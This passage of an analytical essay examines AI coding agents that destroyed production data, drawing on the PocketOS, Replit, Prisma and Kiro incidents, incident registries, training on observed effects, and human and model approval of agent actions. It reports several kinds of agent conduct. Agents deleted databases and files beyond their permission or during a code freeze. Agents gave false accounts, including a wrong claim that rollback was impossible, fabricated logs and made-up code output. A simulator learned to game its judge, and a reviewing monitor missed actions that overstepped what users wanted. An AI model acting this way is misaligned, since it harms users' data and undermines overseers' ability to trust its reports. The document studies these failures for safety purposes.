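Railway recovered the data from a snapshot of the disk. Another customer later asked for the same help after an SQL command destroyed the tables in a production database. The answer in docrocket-mad's forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that the snapshots don't cover commands run inside a database. So Railway could undo the deletion of the whole disk but might not have been able to undo a command that emptied the database on it. Crane didn't know this, and Railway couldn't tell him for more than 30 hours whether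 recovery was possible, so the agent could hardly have predicted it.

The PocketOS agent could have found out other things. Railway's documentation for `volumeDelete` warns that deletion is permanent, as a Railway employee pointed out in a reply in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). The employee was answering a customer who had deleted the wrong production volume with the same request eleven days before the agent did (*PostgresSQL Volume lost*, 2026). Railway's documentation also warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The agent's token had access to everything, so the agent could probably have used it to look up which environment the volume belonged to.

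It is less certain whether the agent checked any of this, because Crane published the agent's final command but not a full log of what it had read. The agent may have guessed, as agents in UnderspecBench often did when they couldn't tell which target the user meant. Even if the volume had belonged to staging, nobody had asked the agent to delete it.

Railway has since changed its API so that deleted volumes can be recovered for 48 hours, as was already the case for deletions made through its website. Had that delay been in place, the agent's mistake would probably have caused PocketOS only a short outage, whatever the agent knew.

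### What a confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't read the documentation, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent's own account of what it did, and the reply appeared in many of the headlines.

A model generates such an answer from the text in its context, which by then included the command, a list of safety rules and a question from an owner who had just lost his database. The same apology could come from an agent that had never thought about production, one that had considered the risk and dismissed it, or a different model that had only read the transcript.

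Parts of a confession are still useful because someone can check them. A log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but it couldn't confirm that the agent "guessed", which is a claim about what the model represented before it acted. The agent also stretched the evidence to fit the accusation by quoting a rule against destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, although deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advises caution about the details, since some of them came from the chatbot.

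An agent's account of an accident can be wrong. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that hosts and builds software, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying it out, even though he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. The agent then told him that it couldn't restore the database. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the agent was wrong and the rollback worked.

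The agent could have looked this up. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, a recoverable mistake could have become a permanent loss. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent later said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. There is no reason to trust that explanation more than the agent's incorrect claim about the rollback.

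Missing knowledge doesn't explain the deletion very well, because Lemkin had told the agent about the freeze. Violating the freeze caused damage because the agent could change production data while doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating the development and production databases and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan, according to Fortune (2025).

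False accounts also turn up in less famous cases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reviewed problem reports on the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary use. In 86 of them, an agent claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something. In 53, an agent made up supporting evidence, such as a fake log. One agent repeatedly claimed to have undone an unauthorised change to a configuration file when it hadn't.

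Replaying the incident would give better evidence than the agent's admission afterward. Investigators would restore everything the agent had in its context just before the command that caused the failure, then ask fresh copies of the model what the command would do, as in the forecasting test with simulated companies. This would work only if the company had kept a complete record.

### A live database in the wrong field

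On 28 July 2026, an agent wiped a live database that it had apparently used as a disposable one, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The fullest account is Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), in Russian.

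The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database changes, to run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To work out what one version should look like, Prisma can replay the project's past migrations in a scratch database, called a shadow database, which it wipes first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of migrations. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

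The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, along with its users and their reviews. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

This agent doesn't seem to have lacked a local fact, because it had the live database's address and passed it to the command. What it needed was a general fact about Prisma that is in the documentation. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) quotes the documentation's warning that using the same address for both databases might delete all the data. The accident therefore fits somewhat better with the view that models follow text patterns than with the view that they mainly lack local facts. A command called `diff` usually compares things and changes nothing, and that pattern could have misled the agent. But the agent may also have known what a shadow database was and mixed up the two addresses.

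A few minutes later, the agent told the developer that it had to stop and check for damage, and then reported that the database was destroyed. It could evidently connect the command with its effect once the effect was visible.

Madden, who works for Prisma, blames the tools rather than the agents for accidents like this one. He was promoting a new version with no shadow database, so he had a commercial reason to say so. He still has a point, because the old version would wipe a live database without a confirmation prompt if anyone put its address in that field.

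### A test environment that led to the live files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared, so the surviving evidence is second-hand.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment for stock-options analysis software. Some folders in that environment were junctions, Windows links that look and behave much like ordinary folders but point to another location. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

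An ordinary Windows directory listing labels junctions, so the agent could have recognised them. The surviving reports don't establish whether it ran such a listing, or whether it saw the label on a junction but didn't know how its delete command would treat one.

The case weakens the argument for relying on a test environment rather than on the model's knowledge, because the test environment gave access to the live files. Someone has to know that a test copy is separate from the live files before trying anything dangerous on it.

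The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, including the history that could have restored the files. Commenters on Reddit criticised the developer for having no remote copy. PocketOS had much the same problem because it kept backups on its volume.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Companies sometimes disagree about whether AI caused an accident. According to GeekWire's summary, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

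Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second event at Amazon Web Services "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

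The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible. A badly configured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. Kiro may even have correctly predicted that recreating the environment would fix the original problem, but not accounted for what would happen in the meantime. Neither side has published a log of what Kiro checked before the deletion. Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that it saw the lack of review as part of the problem.

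In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon acknowledged that one involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed incorrect advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause unrelated to AI, which is a strange description, although a new employee who trusted the same wiki could have given the same advice. Of these cases, this outage is the clearest example of a model lacking current information specific to the company.

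GeekWire notes that Amazon sells agents, so reports of outages caused by AI are unwelcome to it. Other parties also have interests. Crane had contacted lawyers when he blamed Cursor and Railway, and Railway recommended using its own agent instead of the raw API. A company can usually find both a bad permission and a bad decision in the same accident, so it can choose which to emphasise.

### What the counts leave out

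*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents with AI agents, of which 72 caused harm in the wild. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, followed by data disclosure and escapes from containment, with 10 each. Most of the harm came from the agents' own decisions, whereas researchers mostly demonstrate attacks in which an outsider plants instructions for an agent to read. Al Hasan and Biswas found 134 destructive operations and 170 cases of data loss among their 547 failures.

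These counts establish that the problem isn't limited to a few famous accidents. They can't establish how often agents cause damage. If $N$ is the number of public cases, $r$ the share of all cases that become public, and $E$ the number of risky actions that agents take, the rate of damage is

$$\frac{N}{rE}$$

Nobody knows $r$ or $E$. If a tenth of cases became public and agents had taken 10 billion risky actions, the 32 public cases of data loss would imply a rate of about one in 31 million actions. If a hundredth became public and agents had taken 100 million risky actions, the rate would be about one in 31,000. The total number of commands is known for InfraBench's audit, but those agents were working on benchmark tasks.

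*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of 487 records, including 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Kumar, HN and colleagues warn that the records can't provide failure rates, partly because people seldom report the times when a safeguard works. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

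Their data also show how such records can mislead. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of cases with assistants and 54% with fully autonomous agents. Separating the records by how each case became public shows that this difference is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous.

| How the case became public | Assistants: cases with real harm | Fully autonomous agents: cases with real harm |
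|---|---|---|
| Failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 2 of 3 | 17 of 17 |
| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 1 of 57 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 83 | 32 of 59 |

Most of the assistant records are vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm. Among failures with no attacker, harm was about as common for assistants as for autonomous agents, but four cases are far too few for a comparison. These records therefore don't establish that autonomy is dangerous, although it may well be.

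Press coverage affects which failures other collections include. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with 3,754 records from two public repositories, which link to media reports, and excluded 255 of the 950 candidates it screened in detail. A failure that a company fixes by quietly restoring a backup won't appear in either repository.

Slow failures are probably even harder to find. In one case from Al Hasan and Biswas, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data or the prices, and chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill reached $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. The online shop's broken finance report would be even less noticeable, because the finance team would probably fix the query and never tell anyone outside the company.

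Individual users can't estimate the rate from experience either. The developer whose database Claude Opus 5 wiped in July complained that older, "dumb models" had never done that. But an older model with a 1% chance of wiping a database in each project would complete 50 projects without an accident about 60% of the time.

People make these mistakes too, like the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume. Finding out whether agents are worse would require accident rates for people and agents doing similar work with similar permissions. Agents might make fewer mistakes per command and still do more damage in total, because they issue so many commands.

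The records also leave out much of what would explain the damage. In 390 of their 487 records, Kumar and colleagues could find no information about how safeguards had performed, and they had too little information to analyse whether the actions were reversible. Hosting companies are better placed to collect this information. Because Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, it can count how many its customers undo and, if it can tell which requests come from agents, compare agents' deletions with people's. The count would include mistakes that never reach the news because somebody noticed them in time.

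## Whether training on observed consequences closes the gap

Railway's record of which deletions its customers undo could be used to train models as well as to count accidents, because it pairs commands with what happened afterwards. Most code on the internet comes without a record of its effects. If models predict effects badly because they learned mostly from text, training them on records like Railway's should narrow the gap. Several groups have tried this kind of training since 2025, and they differ mainly in how far from the command they look for its effects.

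### The program's own variables

*CWM* (2025) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. To help it learn what code does as well as what it looks like, its developers trained it on execution traces of Python code, including traces of more than 120 million functions. A trace lists each line as it runs and the program's local variables at that moment.

Suppose the online shop has a function that adds a delivery charge to an order and saves the result:

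```
def close_order(net):
    total = net + 20
    save_to_database(total)
    return total
```

A simplified trace of `close_order(100)` would look like this, with two dots for a value that hasn't changed:

| `net` | `total` | Line about to run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | | `total = net + 20` |
| .. | 120 | `save_to_database(total)` |
| .. | .. | `return total` |

The model learns to write the whole trace from the code and starting values, so it has to predict which line runs next and what that line does.

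The last row contains nothing new, even though the function was meant to save the order. Meta's traces leave out global variables and any effects outside the program. A model can learn from them how `total` gets its value, but not what happens to a finance report when somebody renames the column.

Meta also trained the model on 3 million recorded sessions in which agents tried to fix bugs in real repositories, including the system's replies to their commands. To see what each kind of data contributed, the developers trained several 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures:

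| Added to the training data | CRUXEval outputs predicted | SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| Code changes and traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Code changes, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on traces made the model far better at predicting outputs but no better at fixing bugs. The gain in output prediction may partly reflect practice at the same task, because CRUXEval's short Python functions closely resemble the traced ones. The lack of improvement in bug fixing counts against the idea that a better grasp of execution makes a model better at programming, at least in models this small. Training on agent sessions did help with bugs, but the sessions include both what agents do and how systems respond, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

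*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) looked for patterns in the full-size model's mistakes. The model got 85.0% of CRUXEval answers right when it had to write out traces. Strings (pieces of text) made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of those the model got wrong.

Rahmani suspects the cause is how the model divides text into tokens. The characters `-.` form a single token when alone, but inside `a-.-.b` they fall into different tokens. A model asked to split the longer text at every `-.` may therefore miss the separator. In a test of nested functions, the model made no mistakes with lists, sets and five other kinds of data, even five functions deep. With strings, it was right 75% of the time at two functions deep and 25% at five.

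The model got individual string functions right about 95% of the time, so five independent steps should succeed about 79% of the time. One transformation probably leaves the text in a form that makes the next one harder. Column names, file paths and server addresses are all strings, so this weakness could matter in configuration work.

Long runs failed for a different reason. In programs that repeatedly shuffled the values of five variables, accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles, mostly because the model wrote down a line that wasn't in the program, which made every later value wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model had the right values after 128 steps in 90% of cases, or roughly one mistake per 1,200 steps. The model had learned the effects of single lines very well but often lost track of which line came next. An agent predicting the effect of its own next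 command already has the text of that command, although the command may start a script with thousands of lines.

### The reply to a command

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, extends prediction from variables to whole environments. Its models take a session's history and the agent's next action and predict the environment's response, such as a terminal's output, a tool's result or the next screen of a phone app.

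The team collected more than 10 million sessions and trained the models in three stages. The models first learned to predict recorded replies, and the team left most of the replies that merely repeated the request out of the scoring. The models were then trained on about 7,000 examples of reasoning about a reply before predicting it. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours the ones that score well. Another language model supplied most of the score, and programs that checked exact results supplied the rest.

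During this last stage, the model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions because they raised the score it received from the judge. The team describes several countermeasures, including the programs that checked exact results. Still, this behavior is a problem in a predictor whose main use might be to warn people about failures.

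The accompanying benchmark, AgentWorldBench, has 2,170 cases from strong models' sessions on existing agent benchmarks. GPT-5.2 scores each prediction against the real reply, and the benchmark converts the score to a scale from 0 to 100. Clock times and process numbers only have to be plausible, so a model doesn't fail for guessing the wrong second, as it could on EnvSimBench.

| Model | Terminal | Software engineering | All seven areas |
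|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, before the training | 46.1 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 54.0 | 65.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before the training | 55.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 57.7 | 68.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 56.6 |

The training added almost nine points to the smaller model and four to the larger one, which ended up roughly level with GPT-5.4. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so their models may have had similar training. Even so, these results suggest that large general models already have much of the knowledge this training provides.

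The team also ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal sessions alone, starting from a model that had not gone through the earlier stages. Within 100 steps, its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its score on web searches rose from 20.2 to 32.0. The researchers conclude that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. That may be partly right, but some of the improvement probably came from learning how to act as a simulator, including how complete a reply should be, because a terminal session contains very little about what a search engine would return and the gains appeared within the first ten steps.

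### Whether better predictions make better agents

Unlike training on Meta's traces, practice at predicting replies seems to have improved performance on agent tasks. The Qwen team put a 35-billion-parameter model through only the reinforcement learning stage, then used it as an agent with no further training. Its score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified. On BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark outside the areas the model had practised, its score rose from 62.3% to 71.3%.

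In one of the Terminal-Bench tasks, the Postfix mail server rejected messages to a mailing list because the list's addresses weren't in its table of known recipients. Before the training, the model predicted that Postfix applies its routing settings before it checks the recipient, and the model tried one routing setting after another until it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the check comes first, so no routing setting could help. The model added the addresses to the table, and the tests passed.

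In this example, a correct prediction about a configuration file led to the right change. The researchers examined the turns in which the model's reasoning explicitly predicted the next reply, and found that the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. But they could count only the predictions each model happened to make, so the two figures may cover questions of different difficulty. The comparison also lacks a control model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else, and that training might have improved the agent too.

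The team also let agents practise inside the simulator instead of real environments. After practice with simulated tools, the score on the benchmark Tool Decathlon slipped from 32.4 to 31.5. It rose to 36.1 when the researchers gave the simulator specific instructions about how to respond, which faults to introduce and what final state the task required. *Qwen-AgentWorld* identifies the starting state as the bottleneck, because without enough detail about it the simulation becomes less faithful and the agents gain less. A model can learn how databases generally behave from ten million sessions, but it still has to be given the contents of the one it is simulating.

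A reply is also an incomplete record of what a command did. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting `report.txt`. The terminal may print nothing, and the effect appears only when somebody tries to open the file. For the column rename, PostgreSQL returns `ALTER TABLE`. A model could predict that reply perfectly without being able to predict that the finance report will fail.

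Long and colleagues turn old session logs into a reference work, which they call a worldbook, instead of training their simulator. A model consults the worldbook while keeping a separate record of what has changed in the current session. In their tests, this gave more faithful replies than putting a description and the history into a prompt. The method is attractive for a company whose systems change every week, because a worldbook entry is easier to correct than a fact in a model's weights.

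### The damage to other programs

Su and colleagues train models directly on the kind of unexpected effect seen in the online shop. Their software starts from a saved copy of a system, confirms that the copy is healthy, applies one change and runs the tests. It records which components broke, then restores the copy and tries alternatives, including a risky change and a subtly wrong one.

Ordinary logs can't provide this comparison. If one company renames a column and another adds one, any difference in damage might come from the companies rather than the changes. Applying each change to the same saved state rules out that explanation.

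The model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters, first learns the answer format by imitating examples and then goes through reinforcement learning. A program scores each attempt by comparing the predicted list of broken components with the real one, so the model can't raise its score by pleasing a judge. A full training set has only 360 executed changes.

In the test, the agent receives a change and lists the components it might affect. It then chooses which of them to update before the change goes live. Its score, or return, is

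$$J = 1 - 0.25\,n_{\text{broken}} - 0.05\,(n_{\text{fixes}} + 1)$$

where $n_{\text{broken}}$ is the number of components left broken and $n_{\text{fixes}}$ the number updated in advance. The extra 1 is for making the change itself. The researchers also trained their own 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's and Qwen's methods for comparison.

| Training method | Return, simulated systems | Broken per task, simulated | Return, real libraries | Affected packages found, real | Broken per task, real |
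|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 0.600 | 0.453 | 27.6% | 0.387 |
| Code World Model | 0.740 | 0.499 | 0.548 | 38.1% | 0.351 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 0.754 | 0.447 | 0.571 | 44.6% | 0.360 |
| Su and colleagues | 0.773 | 0.363 | 0.613 | 49.9% | 0.309 |

The results on real libraries matter more because a break there is a real test failure. In the simulated systems, the researchers wrote the rules that determine what breaks. For example, renaming a column always breaks the other services that read it, and a model can learn that rule without learning much about software.

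On the real libraries, the trained agent left a fifth fewer packages broken and found nearly twice as many of the affected ones, though it still missed half. The return rose by much more than the fall in breakage can explain. At 0.25 per broken package, that fall is worth only about 0.02 of the 0.16 gain. By the formula, the rest must come from making about three fewer updates per task, so the training seems to have taught the agent which packages to leave alone. That is useful, but it is a different achievement from preventing failures. (The arithmetic also implies that the untrained agent made about eight updates per task, which is odd, because the real-library systems described in the paper have four dependent packages each. The real-library score may count something differently.)

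It is also hard to tell how much of the gain depends on learning about downstream breakage. The Qwen method doesn't target such breakage, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the improvement on real libraries. Any training on effects may help, or almost any extra training may help a small model that was struggling with the task. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they would need an ordinary fine-tuning control to isolate the cause. One option is to train the same model on the same changes for the same length of time, but with the outcomes shuffled.

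The way changes were chosen made little difference. With 100 records, seeking out surprising outcomes gave a return of 0.765 in simulated systems, compared with 0.745 for picking changes at random. With 360 records, random selection did slightly better.

In separate tests on real libraries, a smaller predictor scored only 0.198 at best, as mentioned earlier, for breakages through hidden channels, compared with 0.137 for following the recorded graph. Where the graph contained the link, following it worked better than the trained model. In the simulated systems, a simple statistical model based on features such as the kind of change and the distance between components predicted breakages more accurately than the language model.

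Testing can also work better than predicting. An agent that used the small predictor to decide which components to update had a return of 0.757. Testing every dependent component first gave a return of 0.826 when the penalty per test was 0.01, and 0.780 when it was 0.02. Prediction has an advantage only when the penalty is higher than 0.02.

### Tools with declared effects

An agent that foresees damage may still go ahead, so Kovalenko and Redchych trained behaviour instead of prediction. Every tool in their simulated office, EffectWorld, has a declared effect: computing something, reading data, writing data that someone can later correct, or doing something irreversible, which they call destructive. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient cannot unread it.

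The declarations let a program check an agent's record without a human or a judge model. The agent must get the user's confirmation before a destructive action, read data before changing it, and not repeat an action if that would duplicate its effect. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples that followed these rules, mixed with public examples of tool use.

| Tasks | Success before | Success after |
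|---|---|---|
| Familiar office tasks | 53% | 99% |
| Held-out tasks, including new kinds, with distracting extra tools | 52% | 81% |
| An online shop with entirely new tools | 74% | 83% |

On the held-out office tasks, violations of the safety rules fell from 0.15 per task to 0.004. In the online shop, destructive actions taken without confirmation rose from 7 in 547 tasks with the untrained model to 24 with the trained one. Trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying an item. In some cases, the model paid again after the user objected to the wording of its answer.

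The likely reason is that the model was given only the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, not the declarations. It could therefore learn to ask before calling `delete_event` without learning that irreversible actions need confirmation. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this by adding the declared effects to the descriptions and renaming the tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. They suggest that the model needs training examples with destructive tools under many more names.

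Training in one kind of caution weakened another. Adding examples in which the right answer was to decline because no available tool fitted the request made the model better at declining, but its unconfirmed actions in the shop rose to 64. Training that contrasted good actions with bad ones cut them to 5, but success in the shop fell to 67%, compared with 84% for a model given the same amount of extra training without the contrasts.

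No version ever learned to ask which of two people with the same name the user meant. The training examples didn't include that situation.

### What larger models would have to show

Training on effects clearly improves predictions of similar effects, and some of the improvement carries over to unfamiliar libraries and tools. But the two experiments closest to live changes used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, far smaller than those companies would trust with a production database. The benefit may shrink in larger models, as it did for Qwen. To establish a benefit at larger sizes, researchers would need to show that a model trained on effects predicts them better than an identical copy given equally long ordinary training.

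Training on observed consequences would also have to work for systems that behave unusually. Thousands of outcomes teach a model what normally happens, so the training could make it more confident in the wrong answer about an abnormal script like the shop's `archive-orders`. A fair test would report results on such scripts separately.

A test to confirm this would need destructive tools with unfamiliar or harmless-sounding names. A model that had learned the principle would ask before calling them and still complete harmless tasks without constant questions. The strongest current models might already do this without special training, since even the untrained 4-billion-parameter model usually asked before spending money in the shop.

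No amount of training on other companies' systems can take a model below the error floor. A company could try training a model on its own system instead, and it might collect 360 executed changes in only a night or two. It would need a copy of the system that it can restore repeatedly and that includes the finance report. With such a copy, the shop's team could have tried the rename there. Training would make sense only if trials were too slow or expensive to run for every change.

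## What a human approver can know before a change runs

When trials are too slow or expensive to run for every change, a team can ask a person to approve the change instead. At the online shop, the developer's coding agent might show her the line `ALTER TABLE orders RENAME COLUMN total TO total_gross`, a sentence saying that the new name is clearer and that nothing will break, and buttons to approve or reject the change. She can read the SQL and confirm that it does what she asked for. But her only information about the effect on the finance report is the model's opinion that nothing will break.

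### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask users before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A newer post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

Even a careful reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and approves the other 99%. A reviewer who rejects 70 commands at random has a lower approval rate, 93%, but lets through about nine of the 10 dangerous commands.

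Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, and takes this as a sign that users read plans more closely than commands. They probably do, but they also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, which is a less common reason to reject a single command.

An experiment in the same post is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

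The testers had nothing of their own to lose and were paid to finish a task, so they may have clicked faster than the owner of a production database would. Those who had answered 50 prompts may also have been fast clickers from the start, so fatigue might not explain the whole drop. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces most of these prompts. Still, people missed six out of seven clearly dangerous commands, and they would probably find it harder to spot the danger in a column rename, which doesn't look dangerous.

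The new feature, auto mode, has a second model review each action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it allowed, so adding their decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Auto mode did worse on real cases. In an earlier test, the reviewing model missed 17% of the 52 occasions when Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

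In the version Anthropic first described, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' results. If the shop's agent read `archive-orders` and then ran it, the reviewing model would have the script's reassuring name but not its contents. Both posts advise people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves. They need better information than a command and a sentence from the model to do that well.

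### How the model's account can fail

| What has gone wrong | What the developer might read | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know about the finance report | "No other program reads this column." | A search, a query log or a trial |
| The model knows but doesn't mention it | "Renames a column for clarity." | A direct question about the effects |
| The model mentions it unintelligibly | "Cutover may surface binding drift in nightly consumers." | A plainer explanation |

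If the model has no information about the report, asking it for a longer explanation won't help. Its prediction that a change is safe is also weaker evidence than a warning would be, because the models Bogomolov and Zharov tested were biased towards predicting that tests would pass. The developer also can't assume that the agent has taken extra care with a risky change, since Ji and colleagues found that agents acted almost as often when the request described a high blast radius.

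A model may leave out something it knows because nobody asked. Descriptions of code changes usually cover what changed and why, but not what might stop working. The model may also have mentioned the problem somewhere the approver doesn't look. Some of the office agents that Zhou and colleagues tested wrote in their reasoning that a booking would be harmful and then made it anyway. An approver who saw only the booking request would have missed the warning. In cases like these, the approver might learn of the problem just by asking, "What could this break, and who would notice?"

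### When asking isn't enough

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder version of the problem. Suppose someone trains a model to predict what security cameras will show, then uses it to find plans whose predicted footage looks good. One plan keeps a diamond safe in its vault. Another lets a thief take the diamond but tampers with the camera so that the footage looks the same. To predict that footage, the model may have to work out that the plan involves theft and tampering, but its prediction would still show only the diamond in the vault.

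The model could be trained to answer questions about the diamond using examples where people know the answer. It would score equally well on those examples whether it learned to report what it has worked out or to give the answer that a person watching the footage would believe. The two answers differ only when the footage fools people, and the training examples contain no such cases because people knew the answers. ARC, the research organisation that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

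The same thing could happen if the shop trained its agent on approvers' ratings. On Monday the developer would give "nothing will break" the top rating, because she has no reason to doubt it. Training on her ratings would therefore reward answers that match what she already believes, even if the agent had information about the finance report.

Technical changes are easier to judge than the diamond in one respect, because many of their effects eventually become visible. If the developer waited until Tuesday to rate the agent's answer, she would know it was wrong. A trial on a realistic copy could show her this sooner. But she would still give the wrong rating if nobody traced the damage back to the rename, for instance because the accountant fixed the spreadsheet without telling anyone.

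It isn't clear how often current agents hold back knowledge in this way. Silva and colleagues' probes found some information in models' hidden states about which edits would break tests, but a model can't necessarily report everything a probe can find. A harness could show a probe's warning beside the model's account, so the approver wouldn't depend entirely on what the model wrote. If breakages were rare, though, probes as inaccurate as these would raise many false alarms.

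### Whether the model really ran anything

An account can also mention a test that never happened. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied 11,429 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024. The assistant could only write text and couldn't run code or open web pages. A language model picked out likely misunderstandings, and the researchers confirmed 450 conversations in which the user seemed to expect something the assistant couldn't do.

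In 84 of these conversations, the user asked the assistant to run code or report its output. The assistant explicitly said it lacked some ability in only 35.7% of them. In one of the others, it replied "Here's the result of running the above code" and made up the result.

Invented output can be hard to spot. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant wrote a Python script, followed by an "Output" section with two sets of numbers. Both sets add up to 389, but one contains a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list.

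Some users may have been testing the assistant or wording their requests loosely, and the researchers don't claim to have measured how common the misunderstanding is. They noticed that 10% of the users who asked the assistant to run code did so in more than one conversation, while no one who asked for a picture or other non-text output asked again in another conversation. Users can see when a picture is missing, but made-up output looks real, so they may never learn that nothing ran. Similarly, a developer who approves a harmful rename may never hear about the damage and will probably approve the next one as readily.

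Today's coding agents can usually run code, which makes "tested" more ambiguous because an agent might have run every test, one test or none. Al Hasan and Biswas found that some agents claim to have done work without any evidence for it. The harness runs the agent's commands and can keep a record that shows which tests ran. An approver should see that record, including which copy of the system the tests ran on, instead of relying on the model's summary.

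### Reports that are hard to follow

Newer models can also write reports that are hard to read. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) had nine recent models find and fix bugs in five real repositories, and also collected conversations and essays. They counted features that earlier research had linked to difficult reading, such as long strings of nouns, unusual word pairs, and verbs that normally need a living subject (a function "swallows" an error).

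All nine models used these verbs and unusual word combinations more often than people did in comparable writing. To test whether the content required such wording, the researchers machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back. In the coding sessions, this made most of the features less common, so the models could have expressed roughly the same content in more familiar language.

In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original." Programmers call a failing test red, so this means each new test fails on the old code, as a test for a bug should. A manager could easily read it as a warning that the tests are failing now.

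Clark and colleagues suspect that training partly causes this style by rewarding short, correct answers. When they trained a small model with a penalty for length, it began to prefer shorter constructions, including some it hadn't practised. The problem may be shrinking, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

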